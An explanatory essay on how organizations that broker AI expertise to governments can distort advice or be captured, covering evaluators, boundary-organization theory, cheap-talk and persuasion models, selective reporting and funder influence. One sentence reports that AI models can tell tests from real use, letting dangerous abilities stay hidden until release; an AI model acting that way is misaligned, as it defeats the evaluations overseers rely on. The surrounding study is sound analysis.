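# Distortion and capture in organizations that broker AI expertise to governments

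## What organizations that broker AI expertise do, and what can go wrong

Organizations that broker AI expertise collect knowledge about artificial intelligence from the people who study or build it and pass that knowledge to governments. They include think tanks, fellowship programmes, government testing institutes, private evaluators, advisory commissions and international panels of scientists. Their clients, the government bodies that receive the advice, use it to decide whether AI models are dangerous and what to do about them. Few officials can check the advice themselves, so mistaken or slanted advice can lead a government to ignore a real danger or to spend money and political effort on an imaginary one. Scholars have studied similar go-betweens for decades, mainly in environmental policy, and most of the terms for describing AI brokers come from that work.

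### Why governments need brokers

Legislators seldom have technical training, yet they now face many bills on AI. Transformer, in *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, counted 1,346 across 48 US states in 2026 alone. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right, told the publication that congressional staff arrive knowing only that the boss "wants to do something on AI". The shortage of expertise predates chatbots: in a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81 percent of senior congressional staff rated access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had.

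Congress could hire more engineers, but AI companies pay far better, and a government engineer would still not know what goes on inside a company. Developers use some of their models internally, and governments learn about that use only when a company chooses to disclose it, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the gaps in Britain's rules include a lack of statutory powers to access models and a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

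Companies fill the gap themselves by lobbying and by sponsoring briefings that, Transformer reports, carry messages that suit them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined, though Meta and Google lobby on much besides AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants a broker who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told". That is hard to do from outside the companies, because the broker has to know roughly what they know and must get much of that knowledge from them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel calls the tension unavoidable because regulators need industry's expertise, and seeking it exposes them to industry's influence.

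### Kinds of broker

The Foundation for American Innovation is a typical think tank broker. Its staff answer questions from congressional offices, and it trains mid-career officials in AI policy. It also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that takes them to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, so a think tank may introduce its clients to the industry as well as explain it to them. Fellowship programmes broker expertise by supplying people. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and its past fellows have worked for Republican committee staff in the Senate, majority committee staff in the House and individual senators. The Horizon Fellowship does the same in Congress and the federal agencies.

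Other brokers test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines some models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private evaluators such as the nonprofit METR do similar work. Their findings often reach governments through the company whose model they tested. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), developers increasingly cite outside evaluations to persuade governments that a model is safe to deploy.

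An advisory commission brings together people from several backgrounds to advise one government. *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (Kervin, 2026) describes a recent Canadian example, a group of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders that Prime Minister Mark Carney assembled in October. In the United States, Baird (2026) has asked Congress, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, for a commission modeled on those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11.

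International scientific assessments work on the largest scale. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its reviewers included AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The United Nations has separately set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has issued a *Preliminary Report*.

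### From the question to the decision

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new AI model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The answer passes through several people or organizations, and each can introduce errors.

Someone first has to word the question, and a broker can mislead a client by accurately answering the wrong one. If the evaluator asks whether the model could help at all, the answer is almost certainly yes, since a library could help too. It is harder but more useful to ask whether the model would help more than existing sources do. The wording also determines which topics, such as fraud or job losses, go unstudied. The Ethics Advice Mechanism, which advises the European Commission and published *The next phase of artificial intelligence* in November 2026, calls this stage scoping. A secretariat that links the advisers to Commission policymakers is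 in charge of it.

A foundation, a company, an individual or the government itself may fund this work. The funder can bias the evidence without changing any results, by deciding which studies to pay for. Two think tanks with different outlooks host the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which invites "philanthropic, corporate, and individual investors" to support it. Companies that sell AI can more easily afford to contribute than workers who fear losing their jobs to it.

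The study can go wrong in ordinary scientific ways and in ways specific to AI. Evaluators often get days with a model when they want weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they rarely if ever see training data or a model's internal workings. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. These faults tend to make a model look safer than it is. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for instance if the evaluator treats good marks on a written virology exam as proof that a novice could do the laboratory work.

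A careful finding most easily changes meaning when someone summarizes it. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In a two-page brief, one adviser could report that the tests gave cause for alarm, while another could report that no test had shown the models to be dangerous. Neither summary would be false, but both would omit that the companies did not know whether their models could provide such help.

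The timing of delivery and the people present also matter. Even a good report is useless if it arrives after the vote, and a minister who hears the result from the developer's own staff may hear a different emphasis. Finally, the official who acts may misread the advice, stretch it to cover a case it never addressed, or ignore it, so a bad decision is weak evidence of bad advice. Von Knebel notes that expert panels can be powerful on paper but ineffective in practice because officials misuse or ignore their advice.

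### Terms for the go-between and its advice

The political scientist David Guston calls a body that works between science and government, and answers to both, a boundary organization. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out three criteria. The organization makes it possible to create things that each side can use for its own purposes, such as a patent, which a scientist can use to claim priority and a politician can use to measure productivity. People from both sides take part in its work, often with professional mediators. And it is separately accountable to each side. One of the report's cases was the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund to support research on air pollution.

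The third criterion comes from principal-agent theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose knowledge and conduct it cannot fully observe. A boundary organization has principals in both science and politics, and it stays stable by satisfying both. Guston and colleagues hypothesized that such organizations help useful knowledge move between the two, and used case studies to check whether the idea was plausible. A stable broker could still be inaccurate, because the ministry and the researchers it satisfies could share the same mistake.

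Such a circle may be what the political scientist Peter Haas calls an epistemic community. His *Introduction* (1992) defines this as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging knowledge, and a common policy project. Officials facing uncertainty turn to these networks and delegate work to them, and members who gain government positions can spread the network's views further. Haas did not limit the idea to scientists, though most later researchers did, which Cross (2013) criticizes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Lawyers, economists and former officials who work on AI policy can also belong to one. A broker may draw its staff and reviewers from one such community or several. If it draws on only one, that community's shared beliefs can influence its advice without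 any payment or instruction.

Roger Pielke, another political scientist, sorts experts by how they affect the client's choices. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to a single policy, while an honest broker clarifies or widens them, much as a travel website lists the available flights without telling anyone where to go. An organization that brokers expertise in the everyday sense can therefore be an advocate in Pielke's sense. He considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy but condemns stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents the case for a policy as if it were a scientific finding. Pielke also thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals do, because every individual has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy.

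Some scholars doubt that anyone can be an honest broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, discusses the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom preferred a "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving certain interests and still tries to help solve the common problem. A reader who accepts Lindblom's view will want to know whom a broker serves, even when its report lays out every option fairly.

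A broker needs clients who will use its advice. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, found that advice needs three qualities to be used. Credibility means that the client finds the information scientifically sound. Salience means that it bears on a decision the client faces. Legitimacy means that the process seems fair and takes account of the people concerned. Advice that falls short on any one is likely to fail. For example, the governments that the Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for largely did not read it, because it answered questions they were not asking.

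Raising one quality often lowers another. If officials help to frame a study, it will probably address their problem, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the result. If scientists keep officials out, they protect their credibility but risk irrelevance. Inviting more groups can make the process fairer but the question less clear. The qualities can also rise together, as when local people bring knowledge that the scientists lacked. The *International AI Safety Report* is one compromise. Governments nominate advisers, but the writers keep full discretion over the text, which recommends no policies. Cash and colleagues stress that all three qualities depend on the audience's perception. Clients who cannot judge the science look at who took part and which institutions support it, so they can find false advice credible.

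### Distortion, capture, error and disagreement

Distortion is a systematic gap between what the evidence supports and what the advice leads the client to believe. Capture is lasting control or influence by one interest that bends a broker's advice in its favour, whether or not anyone intends it. The interest may be a company, a foundation, a ministry or a profession. Distortion can occur without capture, for example when like-minded researchers overrate the danger they know best.

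Honest errors have no consistent direction, so a forecaster who is too high one year and too low the next is unreliable but is not distorting anything. Evaluators can also reasonably disagree when the evidence is ambiguous. Two of them may read the same test results differently because one wants strong proof before alarming a minister and the other wants it before reassuring one. Both positions are defensible because governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disagreement becomes distortion when a broker regularly tells the client that only one reading exists.

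Distorted advice can understate the risks of AI as well as exaggerate them. Von Knebel describes a European Union expert group on AI ethics that had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision", and critics accused it of helping to delay regulation.

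An industry's warnings about AI can also serve its own interests, because established firms sometimes gain from strict rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who argued that large firms that had already paid to comply with American limits on cotton dust stopped asking for changes, presumably because the cost kept newcomers out. A large AI developer might hope for the same from costly safety rules. This possibility complicates Baird's argument that when an industry warns of catastrophic harm from its own products, the debate over whether government must act should be over.

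### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss quote Viscusi but object, arguing that rules may also last because laws are hard to change or because the public likes them. Every policy leaves somebody better off, and an industry's gain from a regulation could reflect coincidence, a mistake, or a sound policy with a side benefit.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for claims of regulatory capture. Such a claim should give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong. It should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a special interest, and that deliberate action by the special interest plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Famous cases fall short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the new Interstate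 Commerce Commission alone, predicting that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

The same reasoning applies to a think tank whose advice matches its funder's wishes. The think tank may have convinced the funder, the funder may have picked it because they already agreed, or both may be right. A broker's advice can be distorted without anyone intending it, so the test shouldn't require intent here, but the rest of it still applies. An investigator would need a benchmark, such as the conclusions of reviewers who saw the same evidence and had no stake in the outcome. The investigator would then look for a shift by comparing drafts from before and after the funder's comments, or by comparing the broker's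 advice on subjects that matter to the funder with its advice on subjects that don't. Contracts, emails, appointments and cancelled projects could show how the funder influenced the advice.

By this standard, the case against the European expert group is suggestive but incomplete. The group's membership is evidence of a possible route for industry influence, and the lost red lines are evidence of a change. Critics would still have to show that industry members caused the change. They would also have to show that the group should have kept the red lines, which is partly a question of values.

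Researchers can directly test some suspicions, such as information capture, in which an interest gains influence by controlling the volume, complexity or selection of the information officials receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources from 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Companies were evidently not overwhelming regulators with citations in these comments. But companies can also supply information through lobbying and congressional testimony, and the study did not trace the comments' effect on the final rules.

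In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter concedes that nobody has settled on the warning signs of capture, and that the academics who might judge it increasingly depend on government and corporate money. He and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. They call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new agency, and weak when the regulation still does some good. A government can similarly ask whether it would do better without a broker, since a fellow who is partial to a former employer may still be the only person in a congressional office who can read a technical paper.

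## How an adviser can mislead with true statements

A fellow who is partial to a former employer can help it without lying. The fellow can answer vaguely, choose which tests to request, or pass on only some of the results. Economists and philosophers of science have modeled these choices mathematically, taking the adviser's interests as given and working out how much of the truth reaches the client.

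### Vague answers

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert knows something a decision-maker needs to know, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The expert can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose a minister must decide how strict a rule on AI models should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The minister wants the strictness to match the danger, which only the expert knows, and at first thinks every level of danger on that scale is equally likely. The expert wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than the level that matches the danger. Both consider a rule four times as bad when it is twice as far from the strictness they want.

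If the minister believed exact reports, an expert who knew the danger was 0.5 would say 0.6. The minister would expect this and subtract 0.1, the expert would add more, and the minister would soon learn nothing from the reports. A vaguer report can still be credible. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that an expert with a bias of 0.1 can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The minister then sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An expert who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, the expert prefers the minister to hear "below", and if it is higher, "above", so the expert does best by answering truthfully.

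The boundaries between messages follow the rule t(n+1) = 2t(n) − t(n−1) + 4b, where b is the expert's bias, so each range is 4b wider than the one before it. With two messages, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when the bias is 1/4. At that bias or above, the expert can say nothing credible. A third message is possible only when the bias is below 1/12.

The ranges widen in the direction of the bias, so an expert who leans towards alarm is more precise when reassuring the minister than when warning of danger. The reverse is true of an expert who leans towards reassurance.

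The minister in this model loses detail but isn't misled, and the average rule still matches the average danger. Both the minister and the expert would do better if the minister could trust exact reports. These results depend on the minister knowing the expert's bias. A minister who thought the expert was neutral would believe the exact figures and make nearly every rule 0.1 too strict, which is distortion in the full sense.

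### Adding a go-between

A neutral broker between the expert and the minister can sometimes help by making communication less reliable. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Krishna and Morgan, again with a bias of 0.1. The expert first says whether the danger is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery gives the expert a 5/9 chance to say whether it is also above 0.4. If the expert loses the lottery, the conversation ends and the minister sets the rule at 0.6. An expert who knows of only a slight danger admits that it is below 0.2 rather than risk a rule that strict.

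A broker could run this lottery, but it would only reduce the minister's average squared error from about 0.0308 to 0.0300. With a bias of this size, no neutral go-between can do better. Mediation can help more when the bias is larger. *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (Ivanov, 2014) identifies cases in which mediation helps even though direct talk would convey nothing.

Real brokers have their own interests, but this need not be a disadvantage. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any bias, some self-interested go-between serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one, whose filtering can improve the advice if the two officials have opposite biases.

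These results show that a go-between can help, but a government would still have to find one that does. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied chains of go-betweens who all want to influence the final decision. If nobody randomizes, a chain never conveys more than direct talk would, and the order of the go-betweens makes no difference. Both conclusions can fail when someone does randomize, and Alonso (2022) identifies the added noise as a major source of the gains from mediation. A government that chooses a broker for the broker's contacts or writing has little reason to expect the right kind of noise. However, the comparison is unfavorable to real brokers, because the minister in these models could talk to the expert directly and understand every word.

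### Choosing the test

Advisers often decide which tests to run as well as what to say about them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much an adviser can gain from that choice. Its example concerns a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers fit an official deciding whether to restrict an AI model. The official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model poses a serious risk, and will restrict it if the chance reaches 50 percent. The adviser wants the model restricted whether or not it poses that risk. The adviser picks the test and must report the result honestly, and the official knows how the test works.

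The official never acts without a test and acts 30 percent of the time with a perfect one. The adviser can get the official to act more often by choosing a test that flags every dangerous model and three in seven harmless ones. Out of 100 models, 30 are dangerous and 70 are harmless, so the test flags all 30 dangerous models and 30 of the harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, which is enough for the official to act. The official acts on 60 of the 100 models, despite knowing that only 30 are dangerous and that the adviser chose the test to get this result.

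The official's beliefs are correct throughout. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires only that the official's beliefs after the test average out to the belief before it. The test leaves the official with a belief of 50 percent in 60 percent of cases and zero in the other 40 percent, which averages to the original 30 percent. Within that constraint, the adviser can design the test so that the official's belief is just high enough to act on as often as possible. With a few more false alarms, the probability in flagged cases would fall below 50 percent, and the official would start to ignore the flags.

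The test does not help the official. Without it, the official would make 30 mistakes in 100 cases, all of them missed dangers. A perfect test would prevent all 30, but this one replaces them with 30 needless restrictions, and a threshold of 50 percent means that the official considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad.

A company that wanted to avoid restrictions could use the same method. Suppose officials believe a model has a 70 percent chance of being dangerous, and they restrict models by default. A test that clears every harmless model and slightly fewer than three in seven dangerous ones would lead them to leave almost 60 percent of models unrestricted.

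Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser who may hide a test result gains no more than one who must report it honestly, provided the official knows which test the adviser ran and can verify whatever the adviser reports. The official can treat silence as a sign that the result was unwelcome to the adviser.

The sharp threshold matters more. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who adjusts policy along a sliding scale as the evidence changes. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if their preferred policy moves more than half as far as the socially best policy when the facts change, and with no study if it moves less than half as far. A slanted study is never the best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies nonetheless often favour the industry, and suggest that the audience may not be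 fully rational, that sponsors may distort the results afterwards, or that real incentives differ from those in the example. Deciding whether to allow an AI model's release is closer to the judge's yes-or-no decision than to the politician's sliding scale, so slanted tests could benefit whoever commissions them even if the official is rational.

A second opinion would weaken the adviser's influence, because an official at exactly 50 percent needs only slight independent evidence that a model is harmless to change course. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022), sending the test result through a go-between with its own interests cannot help the adviser either, though adding a second go-between sometimes can.

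### Leaving out results

In the cases so far, the official knew what the adviser wanted and allowed for it. But many officials take a briefing at face value, and an adviser can then give them a false belief just by leaving things out.

Suppose ten teams have each studied whether an AI model poses a serious risk. Each study has a 60 percent chance of an alarming result if the model does pose one, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. The official again starts by putting the chance of serious risk at 30 percent. Five studies produce alarming results and five produce reassuring ones.

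The calculation is easiest in odds, where a 30 percent chance is 3 to 7. Each alarming study multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring study multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. All ten studies are genuine and competent, and together they cancel out, leaving the official's estimate at 30 percent. The five alarming studies alone multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise a trusting reader's estimate to about 76 percent. The five reassuring studies alone divide the odds by the same factor and lower that reader's estimate to about 5 percent.

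An official who knows how the adviser chose the studies can undo the error:

| What the official sees | What the official assumes | Chance that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | These are all the studies | 30% |
| Five alarming studies | These are all the studies | 76% |
| Five reassuring studies | These are all the studies | 5% |
| Five alarming studies | Ten teams did studies, and the adviser shows every alarming one | 30% |
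| Five alarming studies | Ten teams did studies, and the adviser shows five alarming ones if there are at least five | 49% |

In the fourth row, the official can work out that the five missing studies were reassuring. In the last row, there might have been six or ten alarming studies, so the official can recover only part of what is missing. Knowing that ten teams did studies isn't enough unless the official also knows how the adviser chose which ones to show. An official who took the five alarming studies for a random sample of the ten would still end up at 76 percent. If studies are publicly registered before they begin, officials can find the total and more easily ask for the missing ones.

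### A steady supply of misleading results

Research usually accumulates over years, and officials hear some of it from scientists and some from people with an interest in the outcome. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated this process to see whether the tobacco industry's methods could have worked. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest. The industry also funded its own studies and published the ones that suited it.

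The scientists in the simulation can use an old treatment that works half the time or a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 percent. They don't know whether the new one is a little better or a little worse. In each round, those who favour it try it on several patients, share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers initially doubt the new treatment, do no research and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist watches all the scientists and forwards to every policymaker only the results that, by chance, make the new treatment look worse.

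Although nobody falsified anything, under many settings the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, each round multiplies a policymaker's confidence in the truth by a number above 1 for what the scientists report and by a number below 1 for what the propagandist forwards. When the product of the two numbers is below 1, further research makes the policymaker less confident in the truth.

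Most of the propagandist's material comes from small studies. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-patient studies will show it failing more often than it succeeds. The figure falls to about 13 percent with 100 patients and to less than one in a thousand with 1,000. Adding scientists can make matters worse, because it gives the propagandist more flukes to choose from and doesn't help policymakers who still listen to the same few scientists. A long scientific debate also helps a propagandist who is winning. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier found in simulations that slow agreement can keep scientists from settling on a wrong answer too early, so a pace that helps scientists may be bad for the officials who depend on them.

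A propagandist with a research budget can mislead most effectively by splitting it into tiny studies. With enough money for 1,000 patients, they could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selectively sharing other people's results is often more effective, because it costs little and readers cannot dismiss the research as industry-funded.

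An adviser can mislead policymakers even while trying to be fair. In another version of the simulation, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who, to be fair, reported one result for each side in every round. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth, but for many settings much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random, and they were never more accurate than under random reporting. A broker who gives both sides of a dispute equal space in a briefing could have the same effect when most of the evidence favours one side.

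The policymakers in these simulations never suspect the propagandist, and they count a study twice if it reaches them by two routes. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern held.

### Funding researchers whose methods suit the funder

A funder can also influence which studies exist. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher. Scientists honestly disagree about methods, and some methods tend to produce results that a funder likes. The funder supports the scientists who already use those methods. They then publish more, run larger studies and train more students, so the field shifts even though nobody has changed their views.

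Weatherall and colleagues summarize Holman and Bruner's example of a class of heart drugs. Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they worked very well. Others measured deaths and later found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had paid for the studies of irregular heartbeats. Larger studies of the same kind would not have exposed the error, because the researchers had measured irregular heartbeats correctly but wrongly assumed that reducing them would improve survival.

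The selected research may be entirely right. The tobacco industry's research body supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The finding was important, and it also helped cigarette makers by giving them another cause of the disease to point to.

The same thing could happen with AI in either direction. Suppose some teams measure biological risk with written exams, which AI models pass easily, and others watch novices attempt laboratory work, which many fail with or without a model's help. A foundation worried about catastrophe could fund the first group, and a developer could fund the second. Both groups could still work carefully and report their results accurately.

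Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding without further restrictions makes the problem worse. This is probably because independent funders reward past success, and so give more money to the researchers whom industry has already made successful.

### When rival advisers help

If one adviser shows only alarming studies, the official can look for another who shows only reassuring ones. This fully corrects the distortion in the ten-study example, because the two advisers together show all ten studies and the official returns to 30 percent. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines more generally when rivalry between advisers works, assuming that officials can verify any facts an adviser presents.

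They found that an official may not need rival advisers if the official knows which facts matter, knows what the adviser wants and reasons carefully about both. Such an official assumes that anything missing would hurt the adviser's case, so an adviser with even moderately good evidence does better to show it. Rivalry between advisers is generally not enough for an official who is naive or poorly informed. It can make up for these weaknesses if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then one of them will want to reveal whatever the other would like to hide.

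Rival advisers who disagree publicly may still omit the same facts. Suppose four more teams studied the AI model under confidentiality agreements with its developer, and all four got alarming results. Two advisers on opposite sides of the debate might both omit these studies because they need the developer's cooperation. The official would combine the ten studies the advisers did mention and stay at 30 percent, although all fourteen together support about 68 percent. If the four hidden studies were reassuring instead, the full set would support only about 8 percent, and advisers who disagreed about remedies might still both omit them because their budgets depend on public concern. The advisers could also omit the studies simply because neither had heard of them. In each case, the official would have no warning that anything was missing, because the advisers would still argue over the ten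 studies they did discuss.

Rivalry between advisers is harder to use when the official cannot verify what they say. In one scheme, the official threatens that if the advisers' reports disagree, the official will do something they would all hate. Wolitzky doubts that such arrangements are robust, and an honest mistake by one adviser would be enough to trigger the threat. The economist Marco Battaglini proposed asking each adviser about the question in which that adviser has no stake. If one wants stricter biological safeguards than the official does, and another wants stricter cybersecurity, the official can ask the first about cybersecurity and the second about biology. Wolitzky also describes later work by Ambrus and Takahashi, who found that this can fail when there are limits on the possible answers. If both kinds of safeguard share one budget, for example, the first adviser gains by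 playing down the cyber threat to leave more money for biology.

### What the models assume and leave out

The officials in these models either calculate perfectly or trust completely, and most real officials fall in between. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could allow for the chance that someone has filtered their evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can lead to lasting polarization. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most models either let advisers say anything or let them withhold facts but never lie. A real adviser can lie but may damage its reputation by doing so, and a broker who hopes to advise the same ministry for twenty years has more to lose than the expert in a one-round model of cheap talk.

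Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser and the official start with the same belief, but people in disputes about AI often start with very different ones. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, extend the theory to people who start with different beliefs, and *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a persuader who doesn't know what the decision-maker believes. Such an adviser cannot target the official's threshold as precisely.

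In the cheap talk model, the expert knows the truth and wants a different decision. But many brokers believe the picture they present, and choose the studies that support it because they think those are the best ones. The arithmetic of the ten studies is the same in that case, so showing that a selection is misleading does not prove bad faith. We also can't tell from the models how often any of this happens. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation alone cannot show that propaganda delayed tobacco regulation. For that claim they rely on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who drew on documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s.

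The ten-study example also assumes that the studies are independent. If the five alarming studies all used the same exam, together they might provide little more evidence than one of them. A single alarming study raises the official's estimate from 30 percent to 39 percent, whereas a trusting reader who counted all five as independent would reach 76 percent.

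## Dependence on funders

A funder can influence advice without telling anyone what to write, by choosing which organizations to support and which topics to pay for. For example, five studies may all use the same exam because the same foundation paid for them. The people a funder supports may avoid subjects that would displease it and hire colleagues who think as it does, and organizations it dislikes may have to close. Researchers have measured the combined effect most carefully in medicine, while most of the public evidence in AI policy is about who paid whom.

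### What drug trials show

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and most published reports name the funder, so researchers can compare sponsored trials with others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

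| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

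The risk ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding reached favourable conclusions, about 67 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias entered when researchers wrote up their findings. The figures on harms are too uncertain to show a difference.

The sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual checks of method, such as random assignment of patients to treatments, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Checking only the methods would therefore not have revealed the pattern. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other points at which, according to the review, a sponsor can influence a study, including the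 choice of research question and the reporting of results. A company might, for example, test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Companies choose which trials to fund, and they may prefer trials of drugs that already look promising, which would explain part of the difference.

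The same pattern appears in the more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, but only 11 of those trials had declared funding from outside industry. Seven of the 11 reached positive conclusions, compared with 32 of the 40 funded by industry. The industry-funded trials were therefore about 1.26 times as likely to reach positive conclusions, which is close to Cochrane's figure, but a difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance with so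 few trials.

These findings apply most directly when a developer pays an evaluator to test its model, because the developer, like a drug company, has a product to sell. We shouldn't expect the same ratios, even there. Think tank reports are harder to compare than trials because two think tanks rarely answer the same question by the same method. A foundation has no product to sell, but it may still prefer advice that confirms its beliefs. The Cochrane review did not study funders of that kind.

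### What nuclear policy analysts say about their funders

In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas examined whether funding affects think tanks. They checked the donors of 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks, all of which had taken money from companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons, or from governments that rely on such weapons for their security. These criteria were easy to meet, because the second group included every member of NATO and small donations counted.

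Their interviews are more informative. In 2020 and 2021 they spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and to four people who had managed grants for two governments, a defence contractor and a foundation. Direct orders from funders were rare, but the analysts described some. One analyst said they had resigned because a director cancelled a research project under pressure from its main funder. Another had worked for a think tank that closed after its largest donor, the government of a country protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, withdrew its money. This analyst was sure the reason was political, since the think tank had been questioning nuclear deterrence.

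Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one answered "all the time". Some funders counted on this. The contractor's grant manager hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests, and a former foreign ministry official said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future grants.

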